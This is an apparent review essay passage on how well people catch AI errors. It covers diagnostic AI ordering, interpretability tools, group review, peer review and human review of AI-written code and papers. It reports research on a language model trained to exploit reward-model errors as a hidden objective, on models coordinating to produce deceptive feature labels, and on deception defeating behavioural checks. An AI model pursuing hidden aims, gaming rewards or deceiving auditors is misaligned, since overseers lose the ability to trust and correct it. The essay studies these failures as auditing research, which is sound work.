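Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing anything from the AI or saw its suggestion from the start. Everyone answered twice, to keep effort similar between the groups. Both physicians and members of the public did worse when the AI was wrong if they had seen its suggestion first. The apartment experiments pointed to a similar benefit from estimating first, but only among laypeople.

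The order applied to everything the AI provided, including its prediction, so the result supports withholding the AI's answer until the clinician has decided. It doesn't show whether a hospital could get the same protection by showing the answer immediately and withholding only the explanation, which would be easier to fit into a busy clinic.

Deciding first may also make doctors benefit less from correct suggestions. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. The two findings are compatible if a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis resists all advice, good and bad. The right order would then depend on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right five times for every error, as it was for the public in the skin study, deciding first improves overall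 accuracy only if the average gain in accuracy on wrong suggestions is more than five times the average loss on right ones. A clinician whose job is to catch errors, rather than to get the most diagnoses right, could reasonably decide first even if that lowered overall accuracy.

As a compromise, Zewe's report proposes that the clinician commit to a diagnosis before the AI points out other conditions to consider. The radiologists who did badly with a list of five possibilities gave only one diagnosis per case and never had to commit to it before seeing the list. The same list might broaden a doctor's thinking if it came after the doctor's own diagnosis. Researchers could test this by giving radiologists identical lists before and after they make their diagnosis.

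## Tests of interpretability tools as aids to finding errors

Some of the densest explanations of AI outputs come from interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The readers are mostly specialists who know the methods well, but even they must do a lot more reasoning to get from a display of a model's internals to the conclusion that an output is wrong.

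### From a display to a verdict

Suppose a language model says that the capital of the Australian state of Victoria is Sydney. The correct answer is Melbourne. A researcher opens an attribution graph for the model's answer and sees arrows leading to the word "Sydney" from three features (patterns of internal activity) labeled "references to 'state'", "Australia" and "famous cities".

This graph is an invented example, but the first label is real. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, studied features from Gemma-2-9b, an open language model. At the point they examined, 3,584 numbers represent whatever the model is processing. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train for this purpose, converts them into values for 16,384 features:

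f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here x is the model's activity, W and b are numbers the autoencoder has learned, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Typically, fewer than 1% of the features are active at once. Nobody decides in advance what a feature will stand for. A language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a label, and often a language model also scores the label.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a method called Circuit Tracer. It replaces part of the model with a more readable approximation, then calculates how strongly each active feature directly influences the others. The resulting graph can have so many features and arrows that researchers must prune or group them before anyone can follow it.

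To conclude from the graph that "Sydney" is wrong, the researcher has to be right about six things:

1. Each label correctly describes what activates its feature.
2. Each feature covers the whole concept in its label.
3. The approximation worked the way the model did on this question.
4. Nothing important disappeared when researchers simplified the graph.
5. The arrows show a bad reason for the answer, such as choosing a famous city instead of the capital.
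6. The bad reason led to a wrong answer, since a famous city can also be a capital.

An expert in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature that responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's label looked accurate until the expert compared the two features.

If the researcher is right about each point 90% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the researcher will be right about all six only 53% of the time. Someone with an atlas can check the answer in one step. Interpretability tools are more likely to be worth using when nobody can easily check the answer, or when the goal is to find out whether the model is sound. In several of the tests with people, participants had to spot a faulty model rather than a wrong output.

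### Heatmaps and faulty image models

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold animal-recognition models. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and heatmaps of what had influenced the predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

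One model was sound. A second had learned to rely on the background of the photographs, a third had been trained on photographs with wrong labels, and a fourth had lost the learned weights in its top layer. In a fifth condition, the photographs showed breeds the model had never learned.

The sound model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three heatmap methods. The model trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1, but participants overwhelmingly rejected it because of its predictions rather than its heatmaps. They also rejected the model with missing weights and the one given unfamiliar breeds because the predicted breed names were wrong. Participants might therefore have done as well if they had seen only those names.

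The model that relied on the background got 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended it. Most noticed that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they seem to have been unsure how much this mattered, which is the fifth judgement in the Sydney example.

Even an expert reader could have learned little about some faults from the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from a model that had learned the right label for a photograph with heatmaps from a model that had learned the wrong one, and the two sets looked much the same.

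The researchers point out that participants may have relied on the breed names because they already knew about dogs. In an unfamiliar task, people might pay more attention to heatmaps, but they would also be less able to tell whether the model was using the right part of the image.

### Faults that nobody has pointed out

Faults are harder to find when the tester doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, gave 200 people a similar rating task, again with dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The faulty model relied on a "spurious" signal, something in the image that appeared alongside the right answer in training but had no real connection to it.

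The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on such signals and did not warn the other. Some participants saw only predictions, while others also saw heatmaps, concept scores, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A concept score estimates how much the model depends on an idea the user specifies, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
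|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, and that with one, only concept scores led people to reject the faulty model. This is fair if a method succeeds only when people reject the faulty model. But even without a warning, heatmaps and concept scores each lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's rating at 4. That much doubt may be enough for a tester who can send a model back for more tests. The influential images lowered both ratings equally, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

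Concept scores can confirm a suspected problem but are much less likely to reveal an unsuspected one. To get a score for a hospital tag, for example, someone must already suspect the tag and collect images of it.

In the same paper, the researchers also measured what the explanations contained, without human readers. In one test, they added a hospital tag to training images from a single category, so that a model learned to use the tag. They called a model faulty if adding the tag to other images switched its prediction to that category more than 85% of the time, and sound if it did so less than 10% of the time. They then compared each model's heatmaps for tagged images with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and unrelated images score close to 0. These are the results for SmoothGrad, the heatmap method that participants used.

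| Images | Faulty model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 |

In the knee and dog images, the heatmaps marked the tag almost as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model depended on it. The shading over the hospital's printed label on the X-ray, which earlier seemed a good reason for doubt, may therefore be a false alarm. Training people to notice such shading would not solve this, because they would also see it with sound models.

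A model's dependence on background blur was even harder to detect. Heatmaps did not reliably reveal it, and concept scores performed poorly even when the researchers tested for blur directly.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some types of explanation may be effective at detecting unknown spurious signals, and proposes a measure for comparing all types on this task. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. A measure can pick up a small, consistent difference between the explanations of sound and faulty models, but a tester usually has only one model and so can't make that comparison.

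These studies tested older methods on image models, so they don't show how well people would find errors using the features and graphs that researchers now extract from language models. They do show that an explanation can fail either because it doesn't contain the evidence or because readers see the evidence and don't act on it.

### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

The auditing game is the closest thing to a realistic test for specialists. One group of researchers gives a model a fault, and others try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known version in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about errors in the systems that score chatbots' answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim or how it had acquired that aim.

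Three of the four teams found the aim. They had access to the model's internals and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, probing questions and searches through the data. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find it.

This is good evidence that specialists can uncover a hidden aim when they have enough access. It is much weaker evidence that interpretability tools help, because the successful teams could also read the training data. With only four teams, the result could also be luck. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access.

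A cleaner test would give every team the same data and time, but give only half the teams the interpretability tool. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a similar method, in which researchers measure a tool's "uplift", or how much better an auditing agent does with the tool than without it. In the most common version, the model being audited has a hidden objective, an implanted behaviour or secret knowledge.

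Uplift is the right quantity to measure, but it matters who the auditor is. A language model can read thousands of feature labels without getting tired, so a tool that helps a model auditor may still overwhelm a person.

Tests with planted faults raise the same doubt as tests with planted errors in written reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* notes that researchers implant these behaviours through narrow extra training, and warns that results can vary greatly with how they do it and that the same tools may not work as well on behaviours that arise naturally.

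### Circuits that leave out the errors

Even a team that fully understands an explanation can learn only what it contains. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits, the small parts of a model that supposedly produce a behaviour, account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

Their main example was GPT-2 small, an old language model, completing sentences such as "After Sara and Courtney met, Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", the name that appears once. The model had to choose between the two names, and it chose the wrong one in 884 of 100,000 sentences.

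To test a circuit, the researchers kept its parts running and replaced the activity in the rest of the model with averages. They then checked whether the circuit chose the same name as the full model. Earlier researchers had worked out one circuit by hand, and automated methods had found three.

| How researchers find the circuit | Right answers reproduced | Wrong answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
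| By hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Removing connections one at a time (ACDC) | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Estimating each connection's effect (EAP-IG) | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Learning which connections to drop (Edge Pruning) | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The model is nearly always right, so these failures barely affect an overall score. The handmade circuit matches the full model on about 98.8% of all sentences but fails to reproduce about five out of six of the model's errors. There are only two possible answers, so when the circuit misses an error, it gives the right answer. Someone who understood the circuit completely and used it to predict the model would usually expect "Sara" when the model wrongly said "Courtney".

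On a task about documentation for computer code, one circuit showed little gap, reproducing 69.4% of the wrong answers and 65.6% of the right ones. Replacing the activity outside the handmade circuit in a different way raised the share of errors it reproduced to 40.6%, but lowered the share of right answers it reproduced to 91.2%.

Circuits can miss errors even when errors are common in the material researchers use to find the circuits. Zhang and colleagues used science questions that another model got wrong 38% of the time. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the right answers but only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Errors also tend to be close calls, and any simplified version of a model is more likely to change those answers. When the researchers compared errors with right answers that were equally close, some of the gaps on science questions shrank or disappeared,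 but the gaps on the name task remained.

They then tried to repair the handmade circuit, which has 26 attention heads (parts that move information between words). On a new set of sentences, the original circuit reproduced 14.2% of the errors. Adding 63 components, each an attention head working at a particular position in the sentence, raised this to 75.1% and lowered the share of right answers it reproduced by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind raised the share of errors reproduced to a median of 29.3%, so the extra size alone does not explain the improvement.

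The repair also showed why some of the errors happened. The original circuit deals with the names, but the added parts responded to the object too. The researchers replaced what these parts picked up from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have picked up from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that the repair had recovered. A reader of the original circuit would have had no reason to think the object mattered.

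Here the shorter explanation left out the computations behind most errors, and such omissions are the main theoretical argument for more detail. But the repaired circuit is far larger, and Zhang and colleagues measured how well it matched the model without testing whether people could follow it. They also limit their conclusions to the tasks and models they tested. They treat their test as a minimum requirement because a circuit may reproduce an error for the wrong reason.

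Attribution graphs may have a related limitation. Barez and colleagues explain that Circuit Tracer takes as given which words the model attends to, then traces how features influence one another. If the model answered "Courtney" because it attended to the wrong name, the graph could show the effects of that choice without explaining why the model made it.

### People checking machine-written labels

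Mistakes can also enter through feature labels. If language models both write and score the labels, they may share blind spots. Kim and colleagues cite research in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels. Their system, DECODE, puts people back into the process.

DECODE shows an expert 20 passages that activate a feature, labels from three different language models, and automatic scores for each label. The expert decides whether the labels are right and, if they aren't, whether the models missed a pattern in the wording, missed a pattern in the context, or could not have labelled the feature correctly because it responds to unrelated things. An earlier stage looks for pairs of features that split a concept arbitrarily, such as "sta" and "state". A simple classifier learns from the expert's decisions and classifies the features the expert has not seen.

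Three interpretability researchers tried it on all 16,384 features. After a 30-minute tutorial, each made between 138 and 168 decisions in about two hours, and the classifier made the rest. One of the DECODE researchers then spent about eight hours preparing reference answers for 233 of the features, with help from a language model. These answers are one informed opinion, since nobody knows the correct answers for such features.

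The scores below run from 0 to 1. They reflect both how many features of each category the method found and how many of its choices were correct, and they give all five categories equal weight.

| Method | Agreement with the reference answers |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert and the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
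| Experts' own decisions, without the classifier's | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Classifier's decisions only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

The experts were much better than the classifier that copied them, and much better than the automatic scores at noticing features that had no coherent meaning. The automatic method recognised 10% of these features and rated most of the rest as well explained. With the classifier's help, the experts recognised 67–87%. But they also accepted fewer of the good labels, 55–75% compared with 84%, so some of their advantage came from being stricter.

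The reference answers took about two minutes per feature. At that rate, one person would need about 560 hours, or 14 working weeks, to check every feature from this one point in one model. So no one will have carefully checked most of the labels that researchers read in a graph.

Seeing the machine's suggestion first also caused problems for one expert, who read a summary of the labels before reading the passages. For one feature, the summary was "missing". The expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and marked the labels as faulty, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same expert reversed two other decisions in this way. The other two experts looked for a pattern in the passages first and did not have this problem. Three people are too few to prove that the order matters, but clinicians were also better at resisting wrong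 AI advice when they had made their own diagnosis first.

### Internal states in words

Some newer methods skip features and translate a model's internal state directly into words. The simplest, the logit lens, calculates which word the model would produce if it stopped partway through its processing. For the question about Victoria, a researcher might see "Melbourne" in the middle of the model and "Sydney" at the end, which would be a good reason to check the answer.

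Barez and colleagues consider this kind of display particularly accessible but list several ways it can mislead. A word that researchers can recover from the model's activity may have played no part in the answer. The model's middle layers may also store information in a form that the final step decodes incorrectly. A later version, the tuned lens, corrects for this but can hide intermediate steps by making them look like the final answer.

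The Jacobian lens instead estimates how a model's current activity will affect the words it later produces. It works best in the middle of a model (about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5). It also shows fragments of words, so a reader who sees "photo" can't tell whether the model is representing a photograph or "photoperiodism", the response of living things to day length.

These displays remove the vocabulary and notation that make a graph hard to read, but readers still have to make most of the six judgements and may more easily forget to. A display of "Melbourne" shows only that the word was recoverable, but someone who sees it will naturally think that the model knew the answer. A test with readers would therefore need misleading displays as well as accurate ones.

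### Proposed tests with people

Barez and colleagues propose five standards for interpretability methods. Four concern the explanation's relation to the model, such as whether it is complete and whether it stays the same when researchers repeat the analysis. The fifth is whether people can understand and use it, which they would measure in three ways:

- **Prediction:** the chance that people correctly predict the model's behaviour with the explanation, minus the chance without it.
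- **Debugging:** the chance that people fix an error with the explanation, minus the chance without it.
- **Consistency:** how far different people interpret the same explanation in the same way, after allowing for agreement by chance.

Each of the first two includes a comparison group without the explanation, which many studies of explanation tools have lacked. The review also warns that such studies are expensive and that their results will depend on who takes part, since a display that suits interpretability researchers may confuse a doctor.

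None of these three tasks measures whether people notice that an output is wrong, and in the apartment experiments, better prediction did not lead to better error correction. Barez and colleagues suggest a further task in which people see outputs with errors and have to identify the cause. That is useful for engineers, but the participants already know that something is wrong, so the task can't measure how often people miss errors or raise false alarms.

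To test whether a graph helps people check outputs, researchers could ask them to accept or reject a mix of right and wrong outputs with no graph, the real graph, or a graph from a different question. If the mismatched graph changed decisions as much as the real one, people would be responding to the graph's appearance rather than its content.

### The case for looking inside

Defenders of interpretability can reply that checking single outputs is the wrong use for these tools. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that models often solve problems in ways no person would. One image model recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, so its answers would look fine until someone showed it a fish in the sea. A small model learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, using a wave-based method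 that researchers understood only after studying the model's internals.

Outputs could be even less informative if a model behaved well in tests while pursuing another aim. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based only on behaviour are not robust to this kind of deception. If they are right, a hard-to-read display may still be better than none, because people checking the model would have no easier evidence to use. The auditing game fits this argument, since the team that could only question the model failed, though the other teams may have done better because they had access to training data.

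Specialists can also learn to read these displays. The experts who used DECODE already knew about sparse autoencoders, and half an hour of training was enough for them to complete the task. One found the interface dense at first but had no difficulty once its structure became familiar. Specialists have more time than a busy clinician, and can run further experiments when a display looks odd. Zhang and colleagues found the gaps in a well-known published circuit this way.

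The reply is strongest for work that specialists do once per model, on behalf of everyone who uses it. Sharkey and colleagues themselves say that the field is still far from meeting most of its practical goals. But a finding from such work can be much simpler than the analysis behind it. A researcher who learns that the word "bone" can make a model choose the wrong name can write test sentences with different objects, and anyone who can read them can check the model's answers.

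## Second readers, groups and peer review

Zhang and colleagues found the gaps in the GPT-2 circuit by rechecking other researchers' published work. Many errors are found this way. Competent colleagues read or rerun the same work, one notices a problem, and the others confirm it and help repair it. If this process, called collegial correction, works well, a dense explanation could be safe to use even though most of its readers would miss an error in it.

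### How much another reader adds

Suppose each of n readers has a chance p of catching an error, and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reader catches 40% of errors, two together catch 64% and three catch 78%. The gain is smaller if readers tend to miss the same errors.

| Errors caught by at least one reader | One reader | Two readers | Three readers |
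|---|---|---|---|
| Readers miss errors independently | 40% | 64% | 78% |
| Half the errors are invisible to everyone | 40% | 48% | 49.6% |
| All readers have the same blind spot | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the middle row, each reader has an 80% chance of catching any visible error, but even a hundred such readers would never catch more than half of all the errors.

Technically dense explanations can make a group of colleagues less likely to catch errors. Fewer people can follow them, and if only one of three colleagues can, the team's detection rate falls from 78% to 40%. The people who can follow them have often had the same training, so they may also miss the same errors. For example, they might all fill in an omitted step from habit.

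The result also depends on how the team handles objections. Suppose each of three independent readers also objects to 10% of sound outputs.

| Who decides | Wrong outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 40% | 10% |
| Three readers, any objection is enough | 78% | 27% |
| Three readers, majority vote | 35% | 3% |

A majority vote catches fewer errors than one reader alone, because most of the errors found are found by only one reader. Discussion can avoid this problem if the reader who finds an error can show it to the others. They then have to check only one step instead of the whole explanation, and can dismiss the objection if it is mistaken. This works best for what psychologists who study groups call "demonstrable" answers.

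### Groups that follow the AI together

Predicting whether someone will commit another crime is a task without a demonstrable answer. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues had 93 individuals and 92 groups of two or three people predict whether six defendants would reoffend. Participants saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, an algorithm that several US states have used. Groups discussed each case in a chat room and had to agree on an answer.

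| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 47% | 32% |
| Correct predictions rejected | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and the difference in accuracy was not significant. In signal detection terms, discussion made people more willing to accept the algorithm's predictions (the criterion rose from 0.20 to 0.59) but no better at spotting the wrong ones (sensitivity was 0.26 for individuals and 0.24 for groups).

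The chat logs suggest a simple reason, as some groups that couldn't agree decided to go with the algorithm. If group members judged cases independently and as well as the individuals did, groups of three followed the majority, and pairs who disagreed followed the algorithm, then the experiment's 49 groups of three and 43 pairs would have rejected 35% of wrong predictions and 23% of correct ones. The real figures were 32% and 24%, so the way groups settled disagreements could explain almost all of their behaviour. However, the logs don't establish how often groups that disagreed went with the algorithm.

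Chiang and colleagues also compared groups whose members had similar habits of judgement with groups whose members had different ones, measured by how much a defendant's race and type of charge had influenced each member's earlier predictions. The groups with more varied habits relied on the algorithm less but were not significantly more accurate. Variety among readers therefore isn't enough to improve accuracy if none of them can tell which predictions are wrong.

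The experiment provides little evidence about how a group would check a derivation. The algorithm gave no explanation, so nobody could point to a faulty step, and it was right on only 57% of the profiles the researchers prepared. The researchers also moved 22 people who had failed to form a group into the individual condition, which slightly weakens the random assignment.

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) describes three experiments, with 428, 516 and 336 people, in which participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI suggested an answer, and some participants also saw a second opinion. When the second opinion was always shown, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more correct ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. It made no difference whether they were told the opinion came from another person or another AI.

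Lu and colleagues noticed that second opinions often disagreed with the AI when the AI was right, so in their third experiment they let people ask for one when they wanted it. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong suggestions without rejecting more correct ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This result is promising but tentative, because people who choose to ask may differ from those who don't. The second opinions also gave only verdicts, whereas a colleague might point to a specific error that the reader can check, such as "the sign in line 12 is wrong".

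A group can also have someone argue against the prevailing view. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-3.5 as this critic. The 120 groups again judged defendants, but each member made a prediction before seeing the AI's. The critic questioned the AI's prediction in some groups and the group's majority view in others. Some critics only asked questions at the start, while others joined the discussion.

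Only the critic that questioned the AI and joined in the discussion significantly raised accuracy, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.047). With four kinds of critic to compare, one such result could easily be chance. No critic significantly changed how often groups followed wrong predictions. Groups with the critic that seemed to raise accuracy wrote longer discussions, but their members rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than members of groups without a critic did. Critics sometimes repeated arguments or asked about facts that weren't in the profile, and some groups began to ignore them.

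### Reviewers of scientific papers

Peer review is much closer to checking a long AI explanation, because journal reviewers read a dense argument about a subject they know and can point out particular faults. In an experiment published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The papers were real, previously published trials with the authors' names removed, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that they found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 29% to 33%. Godlee and colleagues ran a similar test in 1998 and also found that reviewers missed most of the planted weaknesses.

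If each reviewer catches 29% of the major errors, three independent reviewers would together catch about 64%. They would probably catch fewer in practice, because some errors are harder for everyone to find.

Some reviewers also seem to have been much more thorough or skilled than others. If they had all had the same 29% chance of finding each error, the number of errors each found would have had a standard deviation of about 1.4 at most, but on the paper with the lowest average it was 1.9. Finding a better reviewer may therefore help more than adding an average one.

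The low counts don't show that dense writing caused the misses, since nobody reviewed a plain version of the same papers. Some reviewers may also have noticed more errors than they reported, because a reviewer who finds two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without listing the other seven. But reviewers also miss many real omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* describes a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

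Training peer reviewers has not clearly improved their reviews. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on review quality. The trials' results varied too much to rule out a useful benefit, and some of the "training" was only feedback from editors. Relevant knowledge looks more promising. Editors gave higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology, according to *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training*, although a highly rated review could still miss errors.

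AI conferences ask reviewers for even less detailed checking. NeurIPS, one of the largest, tells them to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, it had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Such disagreement helps catch errors only if the committees disagreed because they found different faults, rather than because they had different tastes.

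### Two readers for each scan

In many European breast cancer screening programmes, two radiologists read every scan, and a third reader or a discussion settles any disagreement. This combines two separate searches with a way to handle false alarms. Radiologists can keep the searches separate by recording their findings before they see each other's.

An AI system could replace one of the radiologists or mark suspicious areas for a radiologist to look at, and these arrangements may catch different numbers of cancers. Suppose a radiologist and an AI would each find 70% of cancers, independently. If they read separately and every finding gets a further look, together they find 91%. If the radiologist instead sees the AI's marks first, follows up every real cancer it marks, and searches unmarked scans only half the time, they find 80.5%, because the radiologist skips some searches that would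 have found cancers the AI missed. The clinicians in the skin-disease experiment also resisted the AI's errors better when they had made their own diagnosis first.

### Code that fewer people read

Software companies rely on second readers. When a developer proposes a change, called a pull request, a colleague can comment on it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer.

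By the end, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

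Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number that received a written comment rose by roughly two thirds. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. People still reviewed carefully, but the amount of careful review grew more slowly than the amount of code.

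The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though according to a footnote it fell from 91% to 85%. They take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, because developers would probably have undone more changes if the company had begun merging large amounts of plainly broken code.

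A steady revert rate can't show that reviewers caught as many errors as before, because developers revert only what they notice. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 pull requests contain a serious defect. Reviewers catch half, and developers later notice and revert a fifth of the remaining 25, which makes five reverts. If reviewers instead catch only ten, 40 get through. But if fewer people now read the code and developers notice only an eighth of those 40, there are still five reverts, even though the number of missed defects has risen by 60%.

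The merge rate is similarly ambiguous, because it stays high if the code is good and also if reviewers approve bad code. He and colleagues acknowledge that all these measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests as a whole (an estimated 2.6 times compared with 1.8). The extra fixes might have repaired old bugs or new ones from AI-written code, and the company's records don't show which. To measure detection, the company would need to plant harmless defects in a sample of pull requests and count how many of them reviewers found.

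Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing of the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people with AI help also closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code got these AI-assisted pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI.

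*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations with AI projects and found a smaller gap. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who submits AI-written code more than how colleagues treat that code.

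When people do review AI-written code, they don't seem to rush. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds was about the same, but AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. The greater danger may be that nobody reads the code. In that case, a clearer explanation would help only if it saved people enough time to read more of the code.

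### Knowledgeable readers and decisive tests

Kirgis and colleagues had AI-written research papers graded by very knowledgeable readers. They took the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and additional computing power for experiments. The submissions' original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

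The reviewers found the papers hard to read, even though Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents to rewrite "inscrutable" drafts. One described the prose as "dense and heavily hedged", and the other could not quickly separate the important points from the noise. They still identified serious faults. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. A reviewer who had spent months on the question could see that this didn't follow, however thorough the experiments looked.

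The agents supplied a script to reproduce all their results, but running it would only have confirmed the numbers. It would not have exposed this fault, because the problems were in the choice of data and the conclusions the agents drew from it.

AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, but it mixed the most damaging criticisms with many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This may have made the papers denser without fixing them, and one automated reviewer criticized a 40-line hedged passage in which the agent argued with imaginary reviewers. A reader who can find errors but can't rank them by severity may therefore be little help to whoever has to fix the work.

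The study doesn't show how well the original authors would distinguish good AI papers from bad ones. They graded only two, rejected both, and knew an AI had written them. Some were also co-authors of the study, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A later attempt at one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same failings, but the original authors did not grade it.

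Interpretability researchers have sometimes corrected one another with a test that doesn't require such deep knowledge of the question. In their 2018 "sanity checks" paper, Adebayo and colleagues applied the weight-scrambling test of faithfulness to heatmaps from image models. Some popular methods failed because their heatmaps hardly changed when the weights were scrambled. Many people had found such heatmaps convincing. Adding more readers would not have exposed the problem, because a heatmap that traces the outline of a bird would have looked right to them too. The test exposed it, and other researchers could repeat the test on their own models, much as a program can recheck a formal proof.

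A dispute about another method has been harder to settle. To find where a language model stores a fact, researchers sometimes replace part of its internal activity with activity from a different input. If the answer changes as though the fact had changed, they conclude that this part stores the fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this method can create an "interpretability illusion", because the replacement may change the answer by activating a route through the model that is normally dormant.

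In a simplified example, suppose a model contains two numbers, a and b. The number a is −1 for one input and 1 for another, but it never affects the answer. The number b would affect the answer, but it is normally always 0, and the model gets its answer from other numbers. A researcher transfers activity from the second input to the first along a direction that combines a and b equally. This changes (a, b) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the answer changes because b is now 1. The researcher may conclude that the model uses this direction to represent the fact, even though b never varies in normal use and a has no effect.

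In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition would also count some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. However, Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method altogether and discuss what further evidence would show that an explanation is faithful, and Wu and colleagues say that the examples have moved the field forward.

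Makelov's and Wu's groups disagree about what should count as an illusion, and rerunning the experiments can't settle that. Both groups understand the method well, so the disagreement isn't due to a lack of knowledgeable readers. Scrambling a model's weights, by contrast, was a decisive test of heatmaps, because a heatmap meant to show what the model learned should change when that learning is gone.

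## Mathematicians checking machine-written proofs

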